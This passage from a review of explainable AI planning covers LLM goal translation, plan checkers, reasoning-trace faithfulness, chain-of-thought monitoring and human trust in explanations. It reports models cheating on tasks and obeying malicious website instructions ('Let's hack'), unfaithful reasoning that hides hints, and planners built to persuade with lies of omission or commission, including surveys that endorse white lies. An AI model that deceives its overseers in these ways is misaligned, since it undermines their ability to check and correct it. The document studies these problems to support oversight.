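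They describe what a person wants as a set of expectations about how often the agent visits certain states. For the parcel, these could be "lab: never" and "parcel delivered: more than never". A reward is misspecified if optimizing it would satisfy the expectations in the person's model, but some policy that is optimal for it in the agent's model violates them. Sometimes no reward avoids this. In the switches example, every reward the supervisor would accept favours the wrong switch, and every reward that leads to the safe state looks like a mistake to the supervisor. Methods that search for the true reward a person had in mind can't succeed in such a case.

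This result depends on what the supervisor can reward. Because the agent can't act in the final states, the reward in this example can only be given for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state itself, the same reward would work in both models, since planning with either one would lead the agent to the switch that is safe in that model. Advice that names an outcome can therefore still work despite a mistake about the actions, unlike advice that names an action. For this reason, Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that an agent should aim to satisfy the person's expectations and recognise when it can't.

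Naming a place instead of an action isn't always enough either. Suppose the owner forbids the lab because there is a delicate experiment inside, but doesn't know that one of its cables runs across the corridor. Fetch obeys the rule, takes the corridor and pulls out the cable. A restraining bolt would correctly detect no violation. The owner expected the experiment to stay undisturbed but never said so, because they believed the rule took care of it. People also leave out outcomes they think are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

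Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to the expectations that could have led the person to choose it, and asks the person about them. For Fetch, a question might be "Do you want me to stay out of the lab, or to avoid disturbing the experiment?" They tested the algorithm on standard benchmark problems. The algorithm needs a model of what the person believes, which is as hard to obtain here as in model reconciliation.

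The other remedy is to correct the person's beliefs before they give advice. If Fetch had told the owner about the cable, the owner would have given a different rule. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested a version of this with 26 people who taught a robot a navigation task by demonstration. Their system showed the teachers example routes from what the robot had learned so far, including routes that failed. This improved the robot's performance, made the teaching more efficient and gave people a better understanding of the robot. The study supports showing people what a robot has learned, but it doesn't test whether an explanation in words would have worked as well.

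## Can a language model's own words serve as the common language?

A rule such as □¬lab ∧ ◇done is exact, but most people couldn't write it. They could easily type "never go into the lab" to a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models have learned the words people use for parcels, mugs and meetings, so they seem to already have the vocabulary that other methods had to collect concept by concept.

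Whether people can rely on a language model's words depends on what the model does. If it works as a translator, it turns a sentence into a formal question or goal, a solver works out the answer, and the model puts that answer into words. Software can check the answer against a formal description of the task. If the model chooses the actions itself and explains why, no separate computation supports its explanation, so people need some other reason to believe it.

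### A model that translates and a solver that computes

Fouilhé and colleagues built a system that answers questions about conflicts between goals. It uses one language model, GPT-4.1-mini, in four roles:

- The **question suggester** offers up to three questions about the current plan, which appear as buttons.
- The **question translator** works out what type of question the person is asking and which goals it concerns.
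- The **goal translator** writes a formula when the person mentions a goal the system doesn't have yet.
- The **explanation translator** turns the solver's answer into ordinary sentences.

Suppose a parent's current plan includes the sports match, and they type, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system handles it like this:

1. The question translator classifies this as a "how" question about the goal "cook dinner". The system already has this goal, so it skips the goal translator.
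2. A solver built on Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, works out which goals the parent would have to give up. The answer is {match}.
3. The explanation translator writes that they would need to cancel the match.

If the parent adds "never bring kids shopping", the goal translator writes □¬at(kid, store), in the same notation as the rule about the lab. The system recognises six types of question, which the researchers collected by interviewing future users of a planner at a manufacturing company.

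The language model never decides whether two goals clash, but it can still misunderstand the person or misreport the answer. To catch misunderstandings, the system first shows the person how it has read the question. It can also translate a formula back into words. In one example, "deliver p2 before p0" comes back as a sentence that names each package's destination, so a person who had other destinations in mind can object. The system has no similar check on its answer. The explanation translator may select and summarise conflicts, and the task in the study had far too many to list, so it had to leave many out. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries were correct.

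The study compared this system with an interface that let users choose from a menu of the same question types and answered with fixed templates. The 131 participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination of goals, each worth a set number of points.

| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
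| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. Individual scores varied by about 4.4 points around the average, so the data fit anything from a disadvantage of about 1.2 points for the language model to an advantage of about 1.8. But people rated the language model's explanations as significantly more helpful.

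The language model group also needed fewer questions, because one sentence can cover many goals. "Can I add any other goal?" makes the solver check every goal that is still missing, and if each check counts as a request, the group made about 42 requests per person. It's less clear that people valued the freedom to use their own words. The system had suggested about 62% of their questions, a feature the researchers added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of any. A menu with better suggestions might have pleased them just as much.

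In the language model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. The template group showed no such link. Motivation seems unlikely to explain the difference, because more motivated people should have asked more questions and planned better in both groups.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the system had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the errors were needless requests for clarification, or cases where the system treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without calling the solver. The second kind of error is more serious because the reply is not based on a new computation. The researchers had switched off the goal translator so that everyone would solve the same task. The 91% therefore applies to questions about a fixed list of 19 goals, not to goals that people make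 up.

### From a sentence to a formal goal

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested the step missing from that study. Their company uses planners to test video games, and its employees wrote 90 goals in plain language. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the formal descriptions of the tasks. Only half of the goals could be expressed in those descriptions. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, handled 92–96% of the goals correctly.

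Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that the description couldn't express. Suppose someone asks Fetch to bring the block to location 2 without scratching it, and the description has no fact about scratches. If the model wrote "block at location 2" instead of replying that it can't express the request, the planner would find a valid plan for a different request. The explanation of that plan would also be correct, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

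Models made many more of these errors with an earlier version of the instructions. The researchers reduced the errors by telling the models why a goal might be inexpressible, for example because a fact was missing or the request was ambiguous. They counted any refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct without checking the model's reason, so the results don't show whether a model can tell a person which word is missing.

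### Writing the whole planning description

Someone still has to write the facts and actions that a formal goal refers to, and language models increasingly write these too. The main reason, given in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), is that this separates two difficult problems, interpreting what the person means and finding a plan once a correct description exists.

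Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built a system that starts from a plain account of a task and the names of its actions. It has to work out the preconditions and effects by itself:

1. The language model writes a description in PDDL.
2. A checking program called VAL reports syntax errors, and the model corrects them.
3. Fast Downward tries to find a plan. If it can't, it reports details such as which actions can never run.
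4. A second language model reads the plan next to the plain account and looks for steps that make no sense. It doesn't see the PDDL.
5. The first model revises the description, with up to 50 rounds in total.

The researchers tested the system on 106 problems from four kinds of task. A plan counted as a success only if it worked in a simulator that the system had never used. The system solved 89.6% of the problems. Earlier methods of writing PDDL, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, solved at most 45.3%, and language models that planned directly solved at most 74.5%.

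One task, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings stacked on pegs, shows why the second model is useful. Language models often produce plans that move a ring while another lies on top of it, because the plain account doesn't mention that this is impossible. The planner's guarantee applies only to the description it receives, so if the rule is missing, a plan that breaks it counts as valid but fails when carried out. An explanation based on that description would also mislead people into thinking the arm can take the lower ring.

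Even when a language model uses a solver, the model may have worked out the answer itself. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasoning traces that three models wrote before producing a formal program, in 2,000 attempts at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block stacking. In 85% of the traces, the model was already working out the answer, although it was instructed to leave that to the program.

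This was usually wasted effort, because the program then computed the answer again. But 9% of the programs copied part or all of the answer from the trace, and some simply printed it. When the trace had the wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that did this was correct, compared with 32% of the programs that searched for the answer themselves. If a program that copied its answer schedules a meeting for ten, it is false to explain that a solver chose the time. The researchers replaced the values in the problem, such as the times when people are free, with placeholders that only the program could fill in. This removed 97% of the premature solving without lowering accuracy.

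### Plans that another program checks

Until recently, researchers argued that language models needed a solver because they could not plan. Fouilhé and colleagues still give this as a reason for their design, but newer results have made it outdated. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, and used VAL to check every plan.

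| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a standard classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the scrambled version, the researchers replaced every name, such as "drive", with a random string. This doesn't affect classical planners, which use only the formal definitions, but every language model that could solve any of the problems did worse. The models therefore rely partly on the names' ordinary meanings, which could mislead them when a task's definitions differ from everyday usage. In the Fetch table, for example, "tuck" also lowers the torso, which the word doesn't suggest.

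Classical planners still have some important advantages. They run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. Some classical planners can also guarantee an optimal plan, which no language model can. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads overall, but its results vary widely between domains. It solved all 45 problems in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in the Rovers domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

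A language model can't guarantee that its plans are correct, but it can still be useful if another program checks them. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this combination, called LLM-Modulo, in 2024. The model suggests a plan, a checker tests it, and the model revises it using the errors found until a plan passes. If the model suggests pick-up, move, put-down for the Fetch robot, the checker rejects the move because the robot's hand isn't tucked. The same error helps the model correct its plan and explains to a person why the robot can't drive off right after picking something up.

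As long as the checker is correct, this method never accepts an invalid plan. When the model keeps failing, the person gets no plan instead of a wrong one. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce a valid plan 87.5% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, since a model often repeats its mistakes. The checker has to be a separate program, because language models are unreliable at checking their own work.

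Checking a plan is much easier than checking that no plan exists. A program can confirm a 500-step plan by going through its steps once. But a conflict between goals, such as "you can't both cook and go to the match", is a statement about every possible plan, so no single plan can confirm it. This is a good reason to leave finding such conflicts to a solver, even when the language model is the better planner.

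### Does the text before an answer explain it?

The reasoning trace is the most obvious place to look for a language model's own explanation. Traces read like a person thinking aloud, with remarks such as "wait" and "aha". When DeepSeek published its R1 model, it presented an "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to this reading in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. Their objection is consistent with the 2021 argument for symbols as a common language, which Kambhampati also led, because that proposal required a grounding for every word and the words of a trace come without one.

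They accept that traces make answers more accurate and that a passage in a trace can be meaningful, but they argue that nothing guarantees that it is. Models learn from human writing, so they may produce phrases that sound like reasoning without carrying out the corresponding steps. Training doesn't correct this, because developers usually reward only the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it follows a nonsensical trace or a sound argument.

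Kambhampati and colleagues' argument covers only the raw text a model writes for itself. Most large AI companies hide this text and show a summary instead, which Kambhampati and colleagues regard as a separate, after-the-fact explanation. They suggest that trust should come from checking the answer, and cite an experiment in which traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

### Networks that learned to search mazes

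The traces of large commercial models are long and ambiguous, so it's hard to tell whether they are correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, a task where a program can check every line of a trace.

The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n, A\* calculates

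f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It always continues from the cell with the lowest f. Suppose the start is at (1,3) and the goal at (2,5). The neighbouring cell (1,4) has g = 1 and h = 1 + 1 = 2, so f = 3. The neighbour on the other side, (1,2), has g = 1 and h = 1 + 3 = 4, so f = 5, and A\* tries (1,4) first. Its trace records each cell it adds to its list and each cell it finishes with.

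Each training example consisted of a maze, its A\* trace and the correct path. The trained models then wrote their own traces, and the researchers' program replayed them line by line. It rejected any trace that, for example, went through a wall, jumped to a distant cell or led to a different path from the one in the answer.

The researchers also trained a second set of models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace of a different maze. These models learned to write text that looks like a search but is unrelated to the maze they were given.

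| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solved after training on correct traces | Share of these with a valid trace | Solved after training on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same type | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| With loops | Same type | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| With loops | Open caves | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

A model trained on loop-free mazes with no traces solved only 10% of them. Writing the extra text therefore helped a great deal, but the text didn't have to be about the maze. When only some of the training traces were swapped for wrong ones, accuracy fell, and it recovered as nearly all of them became wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. It is still unknown why the text helps, but Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that it brings an unfamiliar problem closer to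 ones the model has seen in training.

Further training that rewarded only correct paths widened the gap between correct paths and valid traces. On mazes with loops, the model that had learned from correct traces improved its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Trace length did not reflect difficulty either. When a model trained on complicated mazes received an almost empty grid, it often wrote extremely long traces and failed.

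Part of the mismatch arises because the test is strict: one wrong line among hundreds makes a trace invalid. Traces and answers were still closely linked on loop-free mazes of the type used in training, where nearly 98% of correct answers had a valid trace. The link weakened on longer problems, and on the hardest ones only about half of the correct answers had a valid trace.

The swapped traces are the more striking result. They show that a model can write a convincing search and give the right answer with no connection between the two. Because the researchers created the mismatch on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in models trained in the usual way. Similar tests with larger language models that had already learned from human text gave largely the same results, including on ordinary questions instead of mazes. In a related study that Kambhampati and colleagues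 describe, the traces of DeepSeek's R1 were the best training material for other models, but people found them the hardest to follow.

### Traces as evidence of intentions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defends reading traces for a different purpose, which is to have other programs scan them for signs that a model intends to do harm. The paper has about 40 authors, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It lists cases where this has worked. Models that cheated on a task or obeyed malicious instructions on a website have often written openly that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

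They give two reasons why a trace may contain such signs. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Second, a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text, so a longer chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) builds on the same idea and proposes scoring traces on how readable they are and how much of the reasoning they cover.

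Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a model needs to reason in text, people may not be able to understand that text, because the model could use words as a private code. They expect current models not to do this, since they learned to write from people. Experiments on the maze models can't test this expectation, because those models had never seen human writing. The experiments with larger models come closer to testing it, but the researchers had deliberately trained those models on incorrect traces.

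Evidence from commercial models is mixed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that this test is too harsh, because a hint can influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned there. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

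Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile, and warn that models could stop reasoning readably if developers reward traces for looking good or adopt networks that reason without text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues take the warning as support for their view. They argue that if developers have to protect the link between a trace and an answer, nothing in the model guarantees that link, so traces are a poor basis for decisions about safety. They recommend checking the decisions instead.

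Korbak and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. They don't claim that a trace is complete, and they want monitoring in addition to other safeguards. They also warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. Checking decisions is also limited, because it only works when someone can write down what counts as a correct decision. A checker with Fetch's action table would approve a valid plan to carry the block out of the building unless someone had forbidden it. If the robot's trace mentioned stealing the block, that would be worth investigating even if half of all traces were unreliable.

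The two sides therefore disagree more about reassuring sentences in a trace than about a single alarming one. Someone judging whether a plan is good needs the trace to give the real reasons for it, and the maze experiments provide little support for assuming that it does. One test Korbak and colleagues recommend is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. For Fetch, an engineer could replace "the arm is out" with "the arm is tucked" in the trace. If the robot still tucks its arm before it drives, the sentence probably wasn't the reason.

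Kambhampati and colleagues do not extend their criticism to the commands that a language model sends to other software, because these commands must have a meaning outside the model. When a model that controls Fetch sends the command "move", the robot drives off, whatever the trace contains. A checker can test such a command against the action table before the robot carries it out.

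## When does an explanation mislead the person it is meant to inform?

Suppose Fetch takes the long way round by the corridor. Its owner asks why it didn't go through the lab, and the answer is "The lab door is locked." This answer could mislead the owner in three ways:

- It may not match the planner. A learned policy steers the robot away from the lab because of a bright reflection on the floor, and the software that explains the policy has no concept for reflections.
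- It may match the planner's model while the model is wrong. The planner's map shows the door as locked, but a technician unlocked it this morning.
- It may be true and still lead to a false conclusion. The door is locked, but there is also a cable behind it that Fetch can't cross. The owner unlocks the door and waits for the robot to take the shortcut.

The owner hears the same sentence each time. To find out what is wrong with it, they would have to test the policy with the door open, look at the door, or ask whether anything else is in the way.

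### Explanations in the person's own concepts

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that their method for explaining learned policies could easily feed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The software can cite only concepts that people suggested because they considered them important. If the real cause isn't among these, the software either reports that a concept is missing or cites one that people already suspected.

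The search can keep an irrelevant concept by chance, because it drops a concept only when the action works without it. Suppose the list contains five irrelevant concepts, each of which holds in 90% of states, independently of the others. After ten successful attempts, each concept has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of having been present every time, and the chance that at least one of the five survives is about 88%. After 100 successes, the chance that any survives falls to about 0.01%. More testing removes these coincidences, and the software's confidence estimate is meant to flag them. Neither helps with a concept that always accompanies the real cause, like the status light that turns green when the arm is tucked.

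A wrong explanation is more likely to mislead people when it matches their own guess, because they have less reason to keep asking questions than if it had surprised them. Drawing the concepts used in explanations from several people would reduce this risk.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that one could call any explanation a lie if it describes a symbolic model the planner never used. They use the word only for information that the system has recorded as false.

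### When the planner's model is wrong

An explanation can describe the planner's model accurately and still pass on the model's mistakes. The book describes RADAR, a decision-support system that lets people object. A commander is planning how to fight a fire in the city of Tempe, and RADAR's plan includes several unexpected steps to alert the fire chief. When the commander asks why, RADAR explains that someone must alert the chief before sending big engines and before sending rescuers. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers but rejects the one about engines. RADAR then changes its model and makes a new plan, which needs no further explanation.

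This works because the commander can accept or reject each statement in the explanation separately. It also depends on the commander being right, because if they reject a true rule, their mistake enters the planner's model. RADAR is for experts who know the task in detail, and a newcomer to Fetch would have no basis for rejecting anything.

### Errors that a minimal explanation leaves in place

A minimally complete explanation corrects just enough of the person's model to make the plan the best one in it, so by design it leaves their other mistaken beliefs in place. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot in a damaged building and its supervisor, Dave, who is outside and wants a photo of the swimming pool. Dave's old blueprint shows a direct route from the engine room, but the robot plans a detour through the pump room. The robot reports rubble in two places,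 and Dave accepts the plan.

Later that day, Dave learns that a wall next to the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. Rubble blocks that route too, but the robot hadn't mentioned it. If Dave had sent a rescuer that way instead of asking, the omission could have been dangerous.

The robot could have prevented this with an explanation of the same length. Another pair of facts about the rubble would also have justified the plan, and would still have justified it after Dave heard about the wall. A search for the shortest explanation ranks both pairs equally, so the software has to look specifically for the more robust one.

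The system can also question people to find out what they believe, then shorten its explanation by relying on any mistaken beliefs that happen to support the plan. Chakraborti and Kambhampati find this worrying, although the resulting explanation meets the usual requirements for a good one.

A plan can mislead people without any explanation. If the robot climbs over the rubble along the route Dave expects, he will assume it is going to take the photo, but it could be going to relax by the pool, since the same route serves both goals. An explicable plan matches what the person expects the robot to do, but this isn't evidence that the robot has the goal they assume.

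### Persuasion without the truth

In the original method of Chakraborti and colleagues, an edit may add only what the planner's model contains and remove only what it lacks. Without this rule, model reconciliation becomes what Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the persuasion process. Given the person's model Mᴴ and a plan π, the software looks for any model M′ such that

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

The planner's own model no longer appears in the problem, so the plan doesn't have to be a good one.

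The five-step Fetch plan pick-up, tuck, crouch, move, put-down includes an unnecessary crouch. If a technician knows the whole action table, then Mᴴ = Mᴿ. Under the rule, there are no differences to correct, so no explanation can make the plan look optimal. Without the rule, the single edit "Tucking the arm doesn't lower the torso" is enough. If the technician believes it, then in Mᴴ both tuck and crouch are necessary, and no plan has fewer than five steps. This false explanation is complete and concise by the formal definitions.

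Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguish two types of lie. In a lie of omission, the system denies something in its own model, as when the robot tells Dave that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. In a lie of commission, it invents something, such as rubble in front of that door or a Wumpus, a monster from a classic AI puzzle. Each lie takes one statement and the truth takes two, so a system that chooses explanations only for brevity will choose a lie.

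Lies are harder to compute than true explanations because there are many more false models than true corrections. If two models have 20 entries each and differ in three places, a search limited to true corrections covers 2³ = 8 models, while an unrestricted search could cover up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. This difficulty offers little protection against lies, because a search that tries single edits first has at most 40 to check before it moves on to pairs.

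Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a system lies in this way only if someone programs it to. That is reassuring for software that searches through models, where the rule is an explicit condition in the code. A language model that writes its explanations freely has no such condition, because nothing compares its sentences with a model of the task.

### Should a planner tell white lies?

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people online to imagine searching a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 imagined having a human teammate and 48 imagined having a robot teammate. Another 50 judged how a robot treated its human teammate.

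In the white-lie scenario, the teammate asks about a winding route. The true answer lists several piles of rubble, but the route could also be explained with a single false statement, that a door is blocked. Many participants accepted the lie, and support was highest among those with a robot teammate, at about 60%. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, support disappeared except among participants with a robot teammate.

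Other scenarios produced different reactions:

- Participants split into two camps over falsely reporting that an area was clear in order to steer the teammate elsewhere. It made little difference who the teammate was or whether they would find out.
- When the teammate was a robot, about 60% approved of secretly blocking its path so that it would have to open a door the participant needed.
- Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to a true summary of the map that had played no part in planning the route. People seem to mind an explanation much less when it is unfaithful to the reasoning but true of the world.

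Sreedharan and colleagues take the survey as a sign that lay people are open to deception that is guaranteed to help the team. The evidence for this is thin. Opinions were sharply divided, and participants read in the questions that the lie would achieve its purpose. They acted as the deceiver or as an onlooker, never as the person deceived. Support for deception was also strongest when the victim was a robot, whereas the concern with planners is that they might deceive people.

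Chakraborti and Kambhampati base their case for white lies partly on medicine. An ancient Hippocratic text advises physicians to conceal most things from patients, because some get worse after hearing the truth. Some ethicists accept placebos if the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs a prescription. Like a physician, a robot with better sensors than its teammates knows more than they do, and in a rescue a shorter message might save lives.

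Medicine also offers arguments against deception. Patients can't consent to what they don't know. In the British case *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that they would have refused the operation. Placebos depend on trust, which declines as deception becomes widely known. Doctors also aim to make their patients independent again, which is not a goal of the relationship between a supervisor and a robot.

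Sreedharan and colleagues add that the planner may be wrong because of a faulty sensor or an overlooked fact, and that people may judge a lie more harshly than an honest mistake. A lie also makes such errors harder to correct. If the robot reports the rubble truthfully, Dave can reply that a crew cleared one of the piles this morning, but if it denies that the door exists, he has nothing useful to correct, and a veto like the one in RADAR doesn't help. In Dave's case, lying would shorten the explanation by only one statement.

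Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid such behavior or get people's consent in advance, and that the behavior would have to show benefits over many interactions.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

The 2018 experiments with simulated rescue robots couldn't test people's trust, because every route the robot proposed would work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately included wrong answers. They gave each participant eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The AI model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. The participants were high-school graduates, who could be expected to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems themselves. They received $3, plus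 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

Five groups of 25 people saw the answers. One group saw nothing else, while each of the others also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If half of all answers are wrong, and people accept a share W of the wrong answers and a share C of the correct ones, then

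false trust = W / (W + C)

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust. By their own definition, however, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. These people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw traces accepted wrong answers just as often, but accepted correct ones about 15 points more often. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, by less than four points.

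People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. The rate was seven points lower than with the answer alone, but only one point lower than with traces. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap. The larger gain from traces is harder to attribute to chance. People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either type of explanation and 54% without one, so neither type made them good judges.

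The false-trust rates also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If it were right 90% of the time and people judged as they did in the study, false trust would be about 7% with either traces or two-sided arguments. But people who saw two-sided arguments would reject about 29 of every 90 correct answers, while those who saw traces would reject about 23.

People's sense of being helped was a poor guide to how well they judged the AI's answers. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

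A tool that makes reasoning traces easier to read could also make a misleading trace more convincing. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort traces into labelled phases and displayed them as interactive diagrams. In a study with 18 people, the diagrams improved comprehension and took less effort to read than the raw text. The researchers do not claim that a trace accurately describes what the model computed.

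### Flaws that readers overlook

An answer can be acceptable even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture with a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for that verdict. They planted errors in some of the reasoning. Participants reported whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

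| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Crucial step missing | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented content, and trusted the system less when its reasoning contained them. They usually overlooked missing steps, which barely affected agreement. Language models that the researchers tested as error detectors also tended to overlook missing steps, which were the most common error in reasoning that such models produce on their own.

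Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, which Park and colleagues interpret as agreement weakening scrutiny. But that correlation was only −0.29, and spotting an error could also lead someone to disagree. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" made people less likely to report errors but had no measurable effect on agreement or trust. The researchers estimate that if 40% of readers would notice an error in neutral wording, about 29% would notice it in confident wording.

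### From answers to plans

Both studies tested answers from language models, and Palod and colleagues chose problems that the participants couldn't check. When a plan comes with a symbolic model, a program can check every precondition and add up the costs, so people don't have to rely on an explanation to judge whether the plan works in that model. The findings are more relevant to questions such a program can't settle, such as whether the model matches the world. They also apply to learned policies that have no readable model.

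The result about missing steps probably applies to minimal explanations too. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, while a minimal explanation omits facts that it doesn't need. But if readers often miss a gap in an argument, they are even more likely to miss a fact that nothing in the explanation refers to, such as the third pile of rubble in Dave's building.

Tone is also a concern when software generates explanations from templates. "Moving left requires that there is no skull on the left" reads the same whether the software's confidence in it is 0.51 or 0.99. Adding "probably" to the less certain statements might encourage people to check them.

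Arguments against a plan could be more informative than those in the experiment. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI's answer was correct, and the arguments against it listed mistakes that someone might have made in the calculation. A planner can compute a plan's real weaknesses. The argument for Fetch's route through the lab is that it costs 4 instead of 8, and the argument against it is that it fails if the lab door is locked.

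## What can a person who reviews plans and explanations catch?

Oversight here means that a person can understand what a planner is going to do, and can question, correct and stop it. Explanations help the person understand and question the planner, and advice lets them correct it. Stopping it takes only a working switch, but the person has to notice a problem in time. How much they notice depends on what the explanation covers and how carefully they read it.

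### One plan, checked line by line

Suppose Fetch again has to bring a parcel from the post room to the office, and its owner has forbidden the lab. The route through the lab costs 4 and the corridor costs 8. This time the corridor has a fire door, which must be open for Fetch to pass. A classical planner chooses the corridor, and a reviewer reads four statements before the robot sets off:

| Part of the explanation | Statement | What the reviewer can judge |
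|---|---|---|
| Goal | The parcel will be at the office. | Whether the office is the right destination |
| Precondition | The corridor route requires the fire door to be open. | Whether this rule is correct, and whether the plan respects it |
| Constraint | No step enters the lab. | Whether any of the eight moves breaks the rule |
| Rejected alternative | The lab route costs 4 but breaks the rule. | Whether the rule is worth four extra moves today |

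A person is hardest to replace when checking the goal. If the recipient moved to reception this morning and the goal still names the old room, the planner will produce a flawless plan for the wrong room, and a program that reads only the model can't detect the mistake. Software can check preconditions and constraints faster than a person, but a person can judge whether the rules are sensible. A rejected alternative shows the owner what they give up by keeping a rule, and they might lift it if, for example, the lab is empty today.

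The same four statements would appear if someone had closed the fire door since the last update. The reviewer would catch this only if they knew the door was closed. The more facts a plan relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is out of date. If a plan depends on 20 recorded facts and each has an independent 99% chance of still being true, the chance that all of them are still true is about 82%.

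A learned policy adds another gap, because "Fetch doesn't enter the lab" is then a generalisation from test runs. If Fetch stayed out of the lab on 1,000 test trips, the true rate of entering it could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At 50 trips a day, that is up to about one entry a week. This bound holds only if later trips resemble the tests, so it doesn't cover a crowded corridor if the corridor was always empty during testing.

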